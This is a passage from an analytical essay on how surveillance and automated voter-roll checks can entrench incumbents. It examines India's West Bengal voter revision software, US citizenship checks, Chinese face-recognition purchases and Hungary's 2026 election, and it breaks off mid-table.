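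Davis's position is close to the law in Europe. The European Court required detailed rules and strong safeguards for face recognition, especially for live use, but as Cocito (2024) stresses in *Glukhin v. Russia*, it didn't prohibit the technology. The UN's human rights chief went further, calling for a moratorium on face recognition at peaceful protests until states have independent oversight, strict data-protection laws and full transparency. The statement is excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New technologies must serve, not hinder, right to peaceful protest*.

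When an incumbent has a stake in the election, the safety argument for cameras is credible only if the rules would stop the incumbent from using them to help a campaign. One such rule is a warrant requirement, under which a judge must approve a search for a particular person over a particular crime before the police run it. Glukhin's picket wasn't a crime, so the police couldn't have searched for him under this rule.

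Rallies, party offices and polling stations need a stricter rule, such as a ban on live face recognition except to find someone suspected of serious violence. Some governments have instead made it easier to identify people at public gatherings. Hungary passed a law that allows police to use face recognition to identify people at Pride events, according to CIVICUS Lens, and EDRi's *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe* (2026) mentions bans on face coverings at protests.

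If police erase unmatched faces and number plates after a few days, nobody can search them months later for everyone who visited a campaign office. But deleting footage can also hurt protesters. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* warns that evidence from protest surveillance is prone to deletion, including material that would clear a defendant. A sensible rule would erase routine footage quickly, keep recordings of arrests and clashes, and give defendants access to them.

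Search logs should be kept much longer than the footage. Each entry would record who searched for whom, when and why, and the police wouldn't be able to edit it. Suppose an auditor finds that a force searched for 60 opposition staff and two governing-party staff in the month before an election. That wouldn't prove abuse, because the 60 might include suspects in a real case, but the auditor would know which 62 files to review.

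When detainees in Moscow went to court over the preventive stops, the city's transport department refused to disclose the legal status of people on Sfera's lists, arguing that the lawsuits were an attempt to expose its technical tools. By the end of 2022, detainees had filed 18 of these suits with OVD-Info's help. As of August 2023, the lower courts had rejected every challenge whose outcome OVD-Info knew.

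## Software that decides whose registration is questioned

Officials who control a voter roll can question millions of people's registrations at once, while police who misuse a camera network have to find their opponents one at a time. Anyone whose name is missing from the roll on polling day can't vote. In 2025, India's Election Commission began questioning registrations on this scale with the Special Intensive Revision (SIR), a re-verification of the country's voter rolls.

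West Bengal went through the SIR in the months before its state election on 23 and 29 April 2026. The Trinamool Congress had governed the state for 15 years, and its main challenger was the BJP. The Commission, not the state government, controlled the software, so any stake it had in the result would have come through its ties to the BJP's national government, which has a large say in choosing the commissioners.

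### How the software checked voters

Officials had last revised West Bengal's roll this thoroughly in 2002. In the new revision, voters had to fill in a form linking themselves, or a parent or grandparent, to the 2002 roll. Booth-level officers, mostly state employees such as schoolteachers, collected the forms and typed the details into an app. Voters who couldn't make the link had to bring documents to a hearing, while the others were supposed to need none.

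A voter who was too young to register in 2002 might name her father, for example. The software then compared her form with a digitised copy of his old entry. According to The Reporters’ Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, it marked a record as a "logical discrepancy" in any of these cases:

- The relative's name on the form didn't match the name on the old roll.
- More than six voters had named the same ancestor.
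- A parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter.
- A grandparent was less than 40 years older than the voter.
- The voter's recorded gender didn't fit the name.

Other accounts give different limits. Officials' counts for West Bengal used a maximum age gap of 50 years between parent and child, and The Reporters' Collective found a minimum of 18 in Uttar Pradesh. The Commission didn't publish the rules and kept adjusting the software during the revision, so each account may have been right at some point.

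Most of these checks are simple enough to write in a spreadsheet. The step that read the old rolls and converted them into English used more advanced technology. The Commission also planned to use face recognition to find voters with duplicate photographs, according to The Statesman's *ECI takes AI route to weed out duplicate voters in Bengal*.

### How a spelling became a suspicion

Most of the 2002 roll was on paper and in Bengali script. A computer had to recognise the characters, turn them into Latin letters and compare the result with the English spelling on the current roll, and each step could introduce errors. Many members of the Oraon tribal community spell their surname Xalxo, but The Reporters' Collective found that the software converted the Bengali version to Khalkho and reported a mismatch. The software also flagged people whose records used "Md" in one place and "Mohammed"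 in another. A voter named Nimai Banerjee got a notice after the conversion turned his father's surname into "Byneerjnzee", according to eNewsroom's *From Banerjee to 'Byneerjnzee'*.

Numerals also caused errors. The Bengali numeral for 4 looks like an 8, and The Wire reports that this confusion apparently made the mother of Amartya Sen, the Nobel laureate economist, seem less than 15 years older than her son. The Commission sent Sen a notice, then hurried to correct the mistake. Nearly 1.1 million other voters had the same age-gap flag.

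Small error rates per character add up over a whole name. If the software reads each character correctly 98% of the time, it will read a 14-letter name without a mistake only about 75% of the time, so a strict comparison would flag about a quarter of the voters whose records are correct. Accepting near matches would avoid most of these false positives, but the Commission hasn't disclosed how close a match it required. A senior election official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody knew whether the digitisation was 95% or 60% accurate.

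Name mismatches were by far the largest category. *Massive Irregularities Found in 2002 West Bengal Voter List During SIR* (2025), from the state broadcaster's News On AIR, gives official counts from December. About 8.5 million voters, 11% of the electorate, had a father's name that didn't match, 2.4 million fell under the rule about more than six children, and 1.3 million had a gender discrepancy.

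### From 13 million flags to 2.7 million removals

Published totals for the flagged voters range from 13.1 million to 16.3 million. Much of the difference probably comes from counts being taken on different dates and from double counting. The categories in The Wire's breakdown of a 13.4 million total add up to more than 15 million, so some voters must have triggered more than one rule. The highest totals may count flags instead of people, or include the roughly three million voters who had no link to the 2002 roll.

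The table shows what happened to West Bengal's voters during the revision. Most of the figures come from official data compiled by the economist Ray (2026) in *SIR and the BJP’s Bengal Majority*.

| Stage | Voters (millions) |
|---|---:|
| On the roll in October 2025 | 76.64 |
| Removed before the draft roll of 16 December | 5.82 |
| Flagged for discrepancies, December | 13.1 to 13.6 |
| Still flagged, early January | 9.4 to 9.5 |
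| Removed from the draft by separate applications | 0.55 |
| Awaiting adjudication on 28 February | 6.01 |
| Restored after adjudication | 3.25 |
| Removed after adjudication | 2.72 |

The widely reported figure of 9.1 million removals combines the three groups of removed voters. Ray's figure of 8.9 million is lower because it subtracts newly registered voters. About 40,000 of the adjudicated cases don't appear as either restored or removed, and Ray couldn't reconcile them.

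Only the 2.72 million removals after adjudication, about 30% of the total, clearly followed from the software's checks. The 5.82 million were people for whom officers had received no completed form. Officials recorded 2.4 million of them as dead, 2 million as having moved and 1.2 million as absent. Some of these records may be wrong, but the mistakes would mostly have been made by people visiting homes rather than by the software.

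Officials removed about one in five of the voters flagged in December from the roll. They kept the rest, so by their own final decisions about four in five of the flags were false positives. The true share is higher, because some of the removals were clearly mistakes. The Wire reports that Md Nehal Uddin Anwer, an accountant in Kolkata, brought the serial number of his father's 2002 entry to his hearing, and officials removed him anyway.

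It is much harder to say how many of the 2.72 million removals were wrong. By 7 August, special tribunals had decided 82,782 of 3.81 million appeals, and 91% of the decisions restored or kept the voter on the roll. But that figure includes both removed voters who won their cases and registered voters whose registration was challenged unsuccessfully. It also varies widely by district. In North 24 Parganas all 277 decisions favoured the voter, while in Birbhum 1,091 of 1,264 went against the voter.

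The number of people trying to get back on the roll is in doubt. A lawyer told the Supreme Court in August that about 700,000 appeals sought restoration, according to The Wire. In November, Hindustan Times' *Deleted voters’ appeals to get priority, Supreme Court tells Bengal SIR tribunals* (2026) put the number at 2.22 million. The total number of appeals barely changed between August and November, so new filings can't explain the difference.

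The delay mattered more to the election than the eventual error rate did. The tribunals restored only 139 voters in time for the first day of voting and 1,468 in time for the second, according to Newslaundry's *Only 1,468 voters restored for Bengal’s final phase rolls* (2026).

### What happened in Madhya Pradesh

In Madhya Pradesh, which the BJP governs, the software flagged 23.5 million voters, or 41% of the electorate, more than twice the rate in West Bengal. Asianet Newsable reported that officials in Madhya Pradesh announced notices for the 865,831 voters with no link to the old roll. But most of the people flagged for discrepancies seem to have kept their registration.

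The final roll had 53.98 million names, 849,082 more than the draft, according to The Hitavada's *5,39,81,065 voters Voters' list finalised* (2026). A net increase can hide some removals, but if two million flagged voters had lost their registration, officials would have had to add nearly three million other people in two months. The Reporters' Collective found that there were so many flags that officials in several states abandoned the check.

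The contrast with West Bengal shows that a flag has little effect until somebody acts on it, but not that the Commission spared states run by the BJP. In Uttar Pradesh, another BJP-run state, officials sent notices to 22.2 million voters with discrepancies and 10.4 million without a link, according to The Wire. The software also caused problems there. The headlines collected in The Reporters' Collective's *The Electoral Roll Project* include an October 2026 investigation of more than 87,000 deletion forms that the software had generated without giving a reason.

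### The Commission's reasons and its human checks

The Commission had good reasons to revise the roll. Ray estimates that about 420,000 voters die in West Bengal each year, so 2.4 million dead people on the list would be a believable backlog of less than six years. *West Bengal SIR*, a news agency report reprinted in The Siasat Daily, also includes officials' descriptions of real cases of false family links. In one, eight to ten voters had named the same elderly person as their parent, but a hearing found that the person had only two children. In another, a 64-year-old supposedly had sons aged 60 and 59. An age rule is a sensible way to find such a case.

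The Commission also maintained that people, not software, decided whom to summon. It told the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices" and that registration officers considered each notice before signing it. These officers are responsible for the roll in each constituency and have the legal power to add or remove voters.

Two of the officers told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. Even if four people split 4,000 notices over a ten-hour day, each person would have 36 seconds per notice. The officers selected a batch in the software, printed the notices and signed them. A senior official conceded that whether this counted as applying one's mind was "a question of degree".

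Booth-level officers often knew the families and could have resolved many spelling differences themselves. One estimated that half of the people summoned in his area didn't need to come. Another sent notices over a one-syllable difference, explaining, "I will not risk it." Officers faced little penalty for summoning an eligible voter, but clearing a voter who later turned out to be fake could end their careers.

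The Commission then added more human checks, which probably made things worse. In late January, The Reporters' Collective watched a registration officer open the software and find that the button for approving verified voters had disappeared. The officer could now only delete a voter or forward the case to the district. A district office, an observer and the observer's assistants also had to clear a voter. If four reviewers in a row each wrongly hold up 5% of the eligible voters they review, nearly 19% of eligible voters won't get through.

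These reviewers had no written checklist. One data entry operator, a recent engineering graduate, handled 300 to 350 cases a day using notes that she and her colleagues had written themselves. When a local office replied that it couldn't verify a document because its registers had burned, she didn't know what to do. Neighbouring constituencies accepted different documents for the same problem. At least three district magistrates asked the state's chief electoral officer for instructions and got no reply.

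The investigation covered only a few constituencies and relied heavily on unnamed officials, but the reporters also watched the software in use and published the written orders they obtained. The Commission didn't answer their questions. On 24 November 2025, it told the Supreme Court that its program for finding duplicate voters gave unreliable results. The Reporters' Collective found that the Commission switched the program back on eight days later.

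The Supreme Court eventually had judicial officers decide the outstanding cases. These officers were more independent, but the software had already determined whose cases they would hear.

The removed button is also good evidence for the second premise, about automation. With paper files, the Commission would have had to persuade or order hundreds of officers to stop approving voters, and some might have refused or asked for the order in writing. Here, one change to a central program had the same effect.

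### Who was removed

Muslims make up about 24% of West Bengal's electorate. The Wire reports that 70% of the names on the lists of people removed after adjudication are Muslim, based on a classification by surname. Surnames are an imperfect guide to religion, but classification errors can't explain a gap this large.

The India Forum's *How the Invisible Maths of Electoral Roll Revision Altered West Bengal’s Election* (2026) finds that in constituencies with a larger Muslim share of the population, the earlier removals for death, absence or moving house were less common, while removals after adjudication were more common. The Sabar Institute, a research group in Kolkata, found the same contrast at one polling station in Bhabanipur, the chief minister's constituency. Muslims were 11% of the people recorded as absent, moved or dead, about 30% of those with no link to the 2002 roll, and 72% of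 those flagged for discrepancies.

A neutral rule could produce much of this. Many Muslims in the state have no fixed family surname, and honorifics such as Sheikh or Begum appear in some documents but not others. Larger families also trigger the rule that flags voters when more than six name the same ancestor. The Wire found a correlation of 0.80 between a district's Muslim share and the percentage of voters flagged under this rule, and pointed out that the families of Narendra Modi and Amit Shah could have triggered it too.

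A limit of ten linked voters per person would have flagged at most 180,000 people instead of 2.4 million, and would still have caught the two extreme cases, in which 310 voters had named one person and 389 had named another. Commission data cited by The Wire show that 8,682 people had more than ten voters linked to them, including 50 with more than 20 and seven with more than 100. That amounts to roughly 95,000 to 180,000 linked voters.

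Muslims in West Bengal usually support the Trinamool Congress, so these rules mostly affected the BJP's opponents. The earlier test for a link to the 2002 roll had affected some BJP supporters more. In areas with many Matuas, a Hindu community that has recently leaned towards the BJP, nearly 10% of voters had no link, compared with about 2% in the Muslim-majority districts of Murshidabad and Malda. The Commission later summoned voters with discrepancies as well as unlinked voters, which moved much of the burden from BJP areas to Trinamool areas.

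This is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a partisan motive. According to The Reporters' Collective, the Commission had expected the first test to expose illegal migrants near the Bangladesh border but found surprisingly few unlinked voters there. An honest official might also have looked for another test. After seeing the results, though, that official could have relaxed the spelling and family-size rules before the vote, whereas the Commission chose to send more notices.

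### Whether the removals changed the result

The BJP won 207 seats and the Trinamool Congress 80, according to the Election Commission of India's *General Election to Assembly Constituencies* (2026). A majority requires 148. Several analysts have counted the seats where removals exceeded the BJP's winning margin, but they disagree about which removals to include. The India Forum counts all of them. Grover's *4 tests, 1 question* (2026) leaves out removals of dead voters. Ray leaves out those as well as duplicates and removals by separate application. The last column of the table shows how many seats the BJP would have kept if it had lost all the affected seats.

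| Removals included | BJP wins with a smaller margin | BJP seats left |
|---|---:|---:|
| All (The India Forum) | 105 | 102 |
| All except the dead (Grover) | 82 | 125 |
| Adjudicated, moved or absent (Ray) | 69 | 138 |
| Adjudicated only (Ray, Grover) | 26 | 181 |

The first three rows describe an election that could not have happened. The BJP would lose all those seats only if every removed person was eligible, came to vote and chose the runner-up, and the first row even includes dead voters. The last row is more informative because, even under these assumptions, the Trinamool Congress would have lost the state without the adjudicated removals.

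Ray also calculates that 11 seats would have changed hands if only 60% of the adjudicated voters had supported the runner-up. This overstates the effect, because it ignores how the other 40% would have voted. If they had all voted for the BJP, the runner-up would have gained a net 20 votes for every 100 people restored, and four seats would have changed hands. One of these is Rajarhat New Town, which the BJP won by 316 votes after officials removed 24,132 people through adjudication. The runner-up would have won if those people had favored them over the BJP by 51% to 49%.

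Joshi and Sircar, writing in Scroll, compared how much each constituency's roll shrank with how far its vote moved. Each percentage point of shrinkage went with a shift of about 0.38 points in the BJP's margin over the Trinamool Congress. They found no such pattern in favour of the governing alliance in Bihar, where an earlier SIR removed fewer people. They estimate that without the shrinkage the BJP would have won about 163 seats and had an 89% chance of a majority.

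Lost votes alone probably do not explain the relationship. To produce it, the removed people would have had to favour the Trinamool Congress by about 38 points more than the average voter, which is plausible for the adjudicated group but not for everyone removed, since many had died or moved away. The rolls may have shrunk most in places that were turning towards the BJP for other reasons. However, the model leaves out any statewide effect of the removals, such as making the BJP look like the likely winner. An additional shift of two points back to the Trinamool Congress would have made a BJP majority less likely than not.

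The India Forum's more cautious simulation gives a similar result, with 166 seats for the BJP. It returns the removed voters to the roll and divides them according to how their constituency voted in 2021. Its assumptions err in both directions. It restores the dead along with the living, but it also assumes the removed voters had the same politics as their neighbours, although the adjudicated ones were disproportionately Muslim. It can't account for about 500,000 voters whom officials added in April, because the Commission published no breakdown by constituency.

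The removals were clearly not the only thing that helped the BJP. In Jangipur, a Muslim-majority constituency, officials removed 36,581 people after adjudication, but the margin moved by more than 103,000 votes. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, points to evidence that the Trinamool Congress had lost some of its usual Muslim support. The political scientist Gilles Verniers, quoted in The Caravan's *Control All, Delete* (2026), thinks all estimates of the removals' effect are incomplete at best because nobody can recover votes that people were never allowed to cast. He is right about individual seats with tiny margins, but across the state the BJP would probably have won anyway, with a smaller majority.

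### Citizenship checks in the United States

American officials have also used a central database to question registrations. The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE) was created to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social Security records and let states upload their voter lists in bulk. Supporters argued that only citizens may vote in federal elections and that states had lacked a good way to check citizenship.

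Texas ran more than 18 million voters through SAVE that year and flagged 2,724 as possible non-citizens, or about 0.015%, compared with the 17% flagged by the software in West Bengal. The low rate doesn't show that the flags were accurate. Officials in Travis County said about a quarter of the people flagged there had already shown proof of citizenship. Social Security records can be out of date for immigrants who later became citizens, so errors mainly affect naturalized citizens.

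The Justice Department also demanded complete voter rolls from the states, including driver's licence and partial Social Security numbers, and sued many of those that refused. In early 2026, federal judges in California, Oregon and Michigan dismissed its lawsuits, and the department appealed. The states keep their own rolls, so a federal administration with a stake in the result needs their cooperation or a court order to check every voter, whereas India's Election Commission already had the rolls and the software.

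## Entrenchment: when an advantage lasts

Because the BJP won the West Bengal election, the state police, who can send takedown notices through Sahyog, now answer to a BJP government. That government also employs most of the booth-level officers who collect voters' forms. If the removals helped the party win, they also helped it gain influence over later enforcement. The fourth premise requires that this influence make the party harder to defeat next time, and a single election can't show whether it will.

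Entrenchment is how hard an officeholder is to remove by ordinary means. One way to measure it is the lead a challenger needs among eligible voters to win. In the hypothetical district with the unequal roll check, the challenger needed a lead of 1.24% of the electorate, or about 2,490 voters. An incumbent is entrenched if the required lead is large and stays large, or grows, from one election to the next.

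Popularity doesn't change the figure. A leader with 60% support will win easily but will lose once a majority prefers someone else. Ordinary incumbency advantages, such as name recognition and more press coverage, raise the figure a little, but they pass to whoever holds the office next. Stealing an election can raise it enormously, but only for that election. If the next one is honest, the leader who stole the first has no lasting advantage, although a full term in office gives them time to acquire one.

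For the advantage to last, enforcement has to help the incumbent stay in office, and the incumbent has to use the office to gain more control over enforcement, for example through appointments, budgets, new laws or access to data. Suppose the incumbent in the district wins and adds a matching rule during the next term, so that the software flags 18% of the challenger's supporters instead of 12%. If it still flags 6% of the incumbent's supporters, and officials still fail to clear 40% of flagged voters in time, the challenger now needs a lead of 2.5%. After another term and another rule, with 24% flagged, the challenger needs 3.8%. If an independent body had kept control of the rules, the required lead would have stayed at 1.2%, and an ordinary swing would probably have removed the incumbent eventually.

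### Unrest and police purchases in China

The most careful statistical evidence for such a loop comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether unrest leads the police to buy face recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports. They then searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with face recognition companies.

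The researchers compared each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the following quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts for about 18 extra events, in places that signed an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher than usual before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

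Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A local boom, for example, might lead to strikes and also fill the police budget. The researchers therefore looked for unrest caused by the weather, which is unrelated to budgets. From 18 measures such as rain, thunder and visibility, a statistical program picked the combinations that best predicted where unrest would break out on days when it was also happening elsewhere in China. The unrest predicted by these combinations also increased purchases, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The size of the effect is uncertain because the method splits the data at random. Across 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the original estimate of 0.20.

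It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most software where they expect the most trouble, and a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of protests. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues looked at weather that usually goes with unrest, and found that it had less effect where the police had already bought a lot of AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by more than half.

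Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments buying more technology of every kind. This result is less solid than the finding about purchases, because in the simplest version of the analysis the estimate for AI alone falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Prefectures with more AI and cameras also had somewhat more unrest than others in average weather. The technology seems to have dampened surges in unrest, but it didn't necessarily reduce the total.

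The study also found signs of both halves of the loop. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This supports the second premise, that software reduces the number of people an enforcer needs. Companies that won a security contract in a place with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Police spending helped pay for better software, which the police could then buy.

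None of this shows that face recognition keeps anyone in office. China has no competitive national elections, and Beraja and colleagues reject the idea that its political stability rests mainly on AI. An elected incumbent also has to worry about people who never protest, since someone who skips a protest because of the cameras can still vote for the challenger.

### Surveillance exports and the quality of elections

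Many of the countries that import surveillance AI hold elections that an incumbent could lose. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues) covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold the technology to buyers in 136 countries. China had the most deals (250), followed by the United States (215).

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a purchase that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. The researchers found no such pattern in mature democracies, in purchases of American surveillance AI, or in Chinese exports of other advanced technology.

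They then examined elections in the importing countries, using an index of whether the opposition could run without harassment, whether the media were biased, whether the election was peaceful and whether monitors were present. They compared each country's average for 2005 to 2007 with its average around 2020. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, one standard deviation more Chinese imports during years of high unrest was associated with a fall of 0.53 to 0.70 points, depending on which other factors they controlled for. That is a large decline, since the index has a standard deviation of only 0.6 among such countries. Among 45 mature democracies, there was no consistent decline, and the estimates ranged from a fall of 0.16 to a rise of 0.29.

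Beraja and colleagues think it more likely that some governments bought surveillance systems and weakened elections to increase their political control than that the imports caused the decline. A government determined to harass its opponents can do so without face recognition. Two other results also fit this explanation. The decline was about as large when the AI came from the United States, although that estimate is less certain, and the same kinds of governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest.

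A purchase also doesn't prove use. The researchers found the deals in company announcements and news reports, and some were sales between private companies. A city might buy a "smart city" system and use it only to manage traffic. The data could also miss a government that built its own system.

The study's most direct evidence on entrenchment comes from very few cases. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

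### Fewer protests and longer rule

Other cross-national research covers protest and repression more than time in office. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, quoted in Democracy Digest, found that autocracies using digital repression face a lower risk of protests than those that don't. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, cites Xu's finding that more digital surveillance leads to more targeted repression. An autocrat who benefits from both effects might still fall, because insiders oust most authoritarian leaders, for instance in coups (Yoo and Moon 2025, *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*), and surveillance of public spaces is little use against them.

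These data may also miss some of the most important effects. Gohdes, Koh and Schumann (2025), in *Digital Authoritarianism*, write that the aims of digital authoritarianism include building support for the incumbent, weakening existing opponents and preventing future opposition. Prevention is the closest of these to entrenchment, but researchers can't count the parties that people would have founded if surveillance hadn't scared them off.

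Insiders can threaten elected incumbents too, by running against them. Péter Magyar, who defeated Hungary's prime minister Viktor Orbán in April 2026, had been associated with Orbán's party, Fidesz.

### What Orbán's government had at its disposal

Orbán had been in power for 16 years and had won four two-thirds majorities in a row. In 2024 parliament redrew the constituencies without consulting other parties, and in June 2025 it abolished the limit on campaign spending. Pro-government outlets made up over 80% of Hungary's traditional media. These details come from a joint election report by the Hungarian research institute Political Capital and five other organisations.

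The government had also given the police new surveillance powers. Act III of 2025 effectively banned Pride marches, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, noted that police could now use face recognition to identify suspects in any petty offence. Taking part in a banned assembly was one such offence. Previously, the police could use the technology only for crimes and for petty offences that carried a jail sentence.

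Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee describe the procedure in their *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), written for a UN expert. Police send a picture, which may come from a street camera or their own footage of a protest, to a system run by the energy ministry. The software compares it with a national register of faces and returns the five closest matches, and an officer may choose a suspect from among them. At least four of the five are normally the wrong person, and the police say they keep no statistics on wrongful identifications. A marcher could be fined up to €500, and the state could collect the money like a tax after 30 days even if an appeal was pending. Protesters who covered their faces risked up to a year in prison.

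The police could have used these powers on 28 June 2025, when a record crowd defied the ban on Budapest Pride. Organisers put the crowd at over 200,000, according to *Budapest police say won't prosecute Pride participants* (Silk, 2025). ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that people spotted face recognition vans there and at the Pride march in Pécs. But nine days after the Budapest march, the police announced they would not take action against participants.

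Telex's *Police will not initiate proceedings against Budapest Pride participants* (2025) explains that the city government had declared the march a municipal event and the police had banned it anyway. This dispute may have made fines legally risky. A lack of staff was probably not the main obstacle, because if checking the five matches took an officer five minutes per marcher, 100 officers could have got through 200,000 people in about a month. Fining that many people less than a year before an election might also have lost Fidesz more votes than it gained. Prosecutors instead charged Budapest's mayor and an activist in Pécs as organisers.

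Misuse of personal data during the election was less sophisticated. The government sent party-political messages to email addresses from state databases, including one it had created for covid vaccine information. Átlátszó's *Hungary Votes for Change*, an investigative news report, counts around eighty criminal investigations into forged documents, misused personal data and election fraud. Many involved forged signatures on candidates' nomination forms. The forms included personal identification numbers that aren't public, so the forgers may have had data from an official database. Átlátszó concludes that the abuses it documented appeared to benefit Orbán, but some people's names were on the forms of several opposing parties, so it is unclear who was behind each forgery.

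Someone also added voters, mostly Roma, to the register of national minorities without their knowledge. People on this register can vote for their minority's list but not for a party list, and many learned they were on it only at the polling station. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union received reports covering about 150 people, a tiny number compared with the removals in West Bengal. Journalists also reported a possible covert operation by Hungarian intelligence services against Magyar's party, TISZA. These reports contain no evidence that AI was important to any of the data misuse.

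### Why Fidesz lost anyway

On 12 April 2026, 79.56% of eligible voters turned out, a record. TISZA won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz and its ally KDNP won 38.6% and 52 seats.

Unequal enforcement like that in the hypothetical district could not have overcome this lead. If Hungary had been a single district in which only these two sides competed, TISZA's lead would have been about 16%. If 40% of flagged voters were still uncleared on polling day, the software would have had to flag 73% of TISZA's supporters and only 6% of Fidesz's to reverse that lead. A disparity that large would be almost impossible to hide.

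The most basic reason for the lead was that people felt poorer. According to Political Capital and its partners, most voters had seen their living standards fall since autumn 2022, and from 2023 Hungary had the highest inflation in the European Union. Some of these organisations had fought Orbán's government in court and describe its abuses at length, yet they still give economic failure as one of the main reasons for the result.

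Discontented voters also needed someone to vote for. Political Capital's separate study of the campaign cites a June 2025 poll in which 53% of respondents considered Magyar a competent potential prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán. More people already expected TISZA to win than expected Fidesz to. Most smaller opposition parties then withdrew to avoid splitting the vote, which left five national party lists, the fewest since 1990.

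Fidesz had also lost an important online advantage when Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in autumn 2025. Until then, its side had spent €9.2 million on these advertisements on the two companies' platforms in Hungary, 87% of the total. During the campaign, Fidesz politicians posted two to three times as much as TISZA's but got only half as many interactions. Orbán's government strongly influenced newspapers and television, but it didn't control the platforms where much of the campaign took place. India's government has more leverage over Meta because it can threaten the company's safe harbour in India, Meta's largest market.

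Orbán's side used AI heavily in its propaganda, including fabricated videos about war. The propaganda reached a wide audience but mainly reinforced views people already held. Concern about war fell during the campaign, with the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat dropping from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026.

Political Capital adds that Fidesz misled itself. Pollsters close to the government, such as the Nézőpont Institute, kept finding large Fidesz leads, and much of the party seems to have believed them. "We deceived ourselves," one Fidesz politician said after the election. Anastasopoulos and Lian see a similar problem of corrupted data in autocracies, though there the bad data comes from frightened citizens rather than loyal pollsters.

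Bad polls probably explain Fidesz's surprise better than its defeat. The warning signs were public, and more accurate polls would not have lowered prices. But they might have led Fidesz to change the electoral system in time. Hungary's system gives the largest party a much larger share of seats than of votes. This had helped Fidesz in earlier elections, but in 2026 it gave TISZA 71% of the seats. If seats had been proportional to the votes of the three parties that entered parliament, TISZA would have won about 109, enough to govern but well short of the 133 needed to change the constitution.

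### Whether Hungary refutes the premise

The result shows that an incumbent who dominates the media, writes the election rules and has modern surveillance tools can still lose. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because Orbán's government made little use of its most coercive tools. Political Capital and its partners describe the system as relying on information rather than coercion. The police never fined the Budapest marchers, and there was no mass screening of the voter roll. ODIHR's *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 12 April 2026* (2026), a preliminary report by international observers, notes confidence in the accuracy of the voter register inside the country.

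TISZA could also compete. Eoghan Murphy, who led one of the observer missions, said candidates could campaign freely even though the framework wasn't fair, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Hungary's parliamentary elections*. In Russia, by contrast, the Supreme Court had taken the anti-war party Yabloko off the ballot, so even a large swing against the government could not have put that party in parliament. Hungary therefore suggests a condition for the fourth premise. When discontent is widespread, an unfair campaign may not entrench an incumbent unless the incumbent can also keep the main challenger off the ballot or large numbers of the challenger's supporters off the voter roll.

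The size of the defeat may also have mattered. Orbán conceded, but Political Capital and its partners think that after a narrower defeat, Fidesz could have used its claims of Ukrainian and EU interference to contest the result. They can't prove this, and a government that conceded a landslide might also have conceded a close loss. Still, a peaceful transfer of power after a landslide is weak evidence of what would happen after a one-point defeat.

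Orbán could have been entrenched even though he lost in 2026. For years, Fidesz's advantages may have raised the lead a challenger needed to win, until TISZA exceeded it. But Fidesz's earlier victories don't prove that he was entrenched, because the party might have beaten a weak and divided opposition under fair rules too.

### Taking the system apart

The new government quickly began to undo some of what Fidesz had built. Its first major target was the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had created to counter foreign interference. The office investigated journalists, opposition figures and civil society groups. On 15 June parliament removed it from the constitution, and on 30 June voted by 135 to 44 to abolish it, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026). If TISZA had won only 109 seats, it would have needed other parties'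 votes to pass the constitutional amendment, and the office might have outlasted the government that created it.

Other changes needed less than a constitutional majority. Police approved the 2026 Budapest Pride on 29 May, the Washington Blade reports. A week later, prosecutors announced that they had dropped the charges against the organisers of the 2025 marches (*Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges*, Human Rights Watch, 2026). In October, parliament removed the anti-LGBT provisions from a 2021 law that had been the basis for the Pride ban, according to *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

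The expanded face recognition powers are in a separate law on petty offences. After the change of government, ECNL was still calling for their repeal and described the use of the technology as "unchallenged". Magyar's government may well give up these powers, but while they remain in force, it has a stake in the next election and controls a system that can identify people at its opponents' rallies.

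## Independent electoral bodies

A governing party can't use enforcement to keep itself in office if someone else controls the enforcement. Many countries have tried to apply this principle to running elections. Independent commissions now manage elections in more than 64% of countries, according to *Understanding election commissions as interdependent institutions* by the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body. The foundation attributes the model's spread to the belief that ruling parties can easily manipulate election officials who work inside a ministry.

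International IDEA's *Independence in Electoral Management* warns that setting up a separate electoral body isn't enough to keep politicians from interfering. Formal independence is set out in law, while actual independence shows in how the body and the government behave. Both depend on the same six factors.

| | Formal independence | Actual independence |
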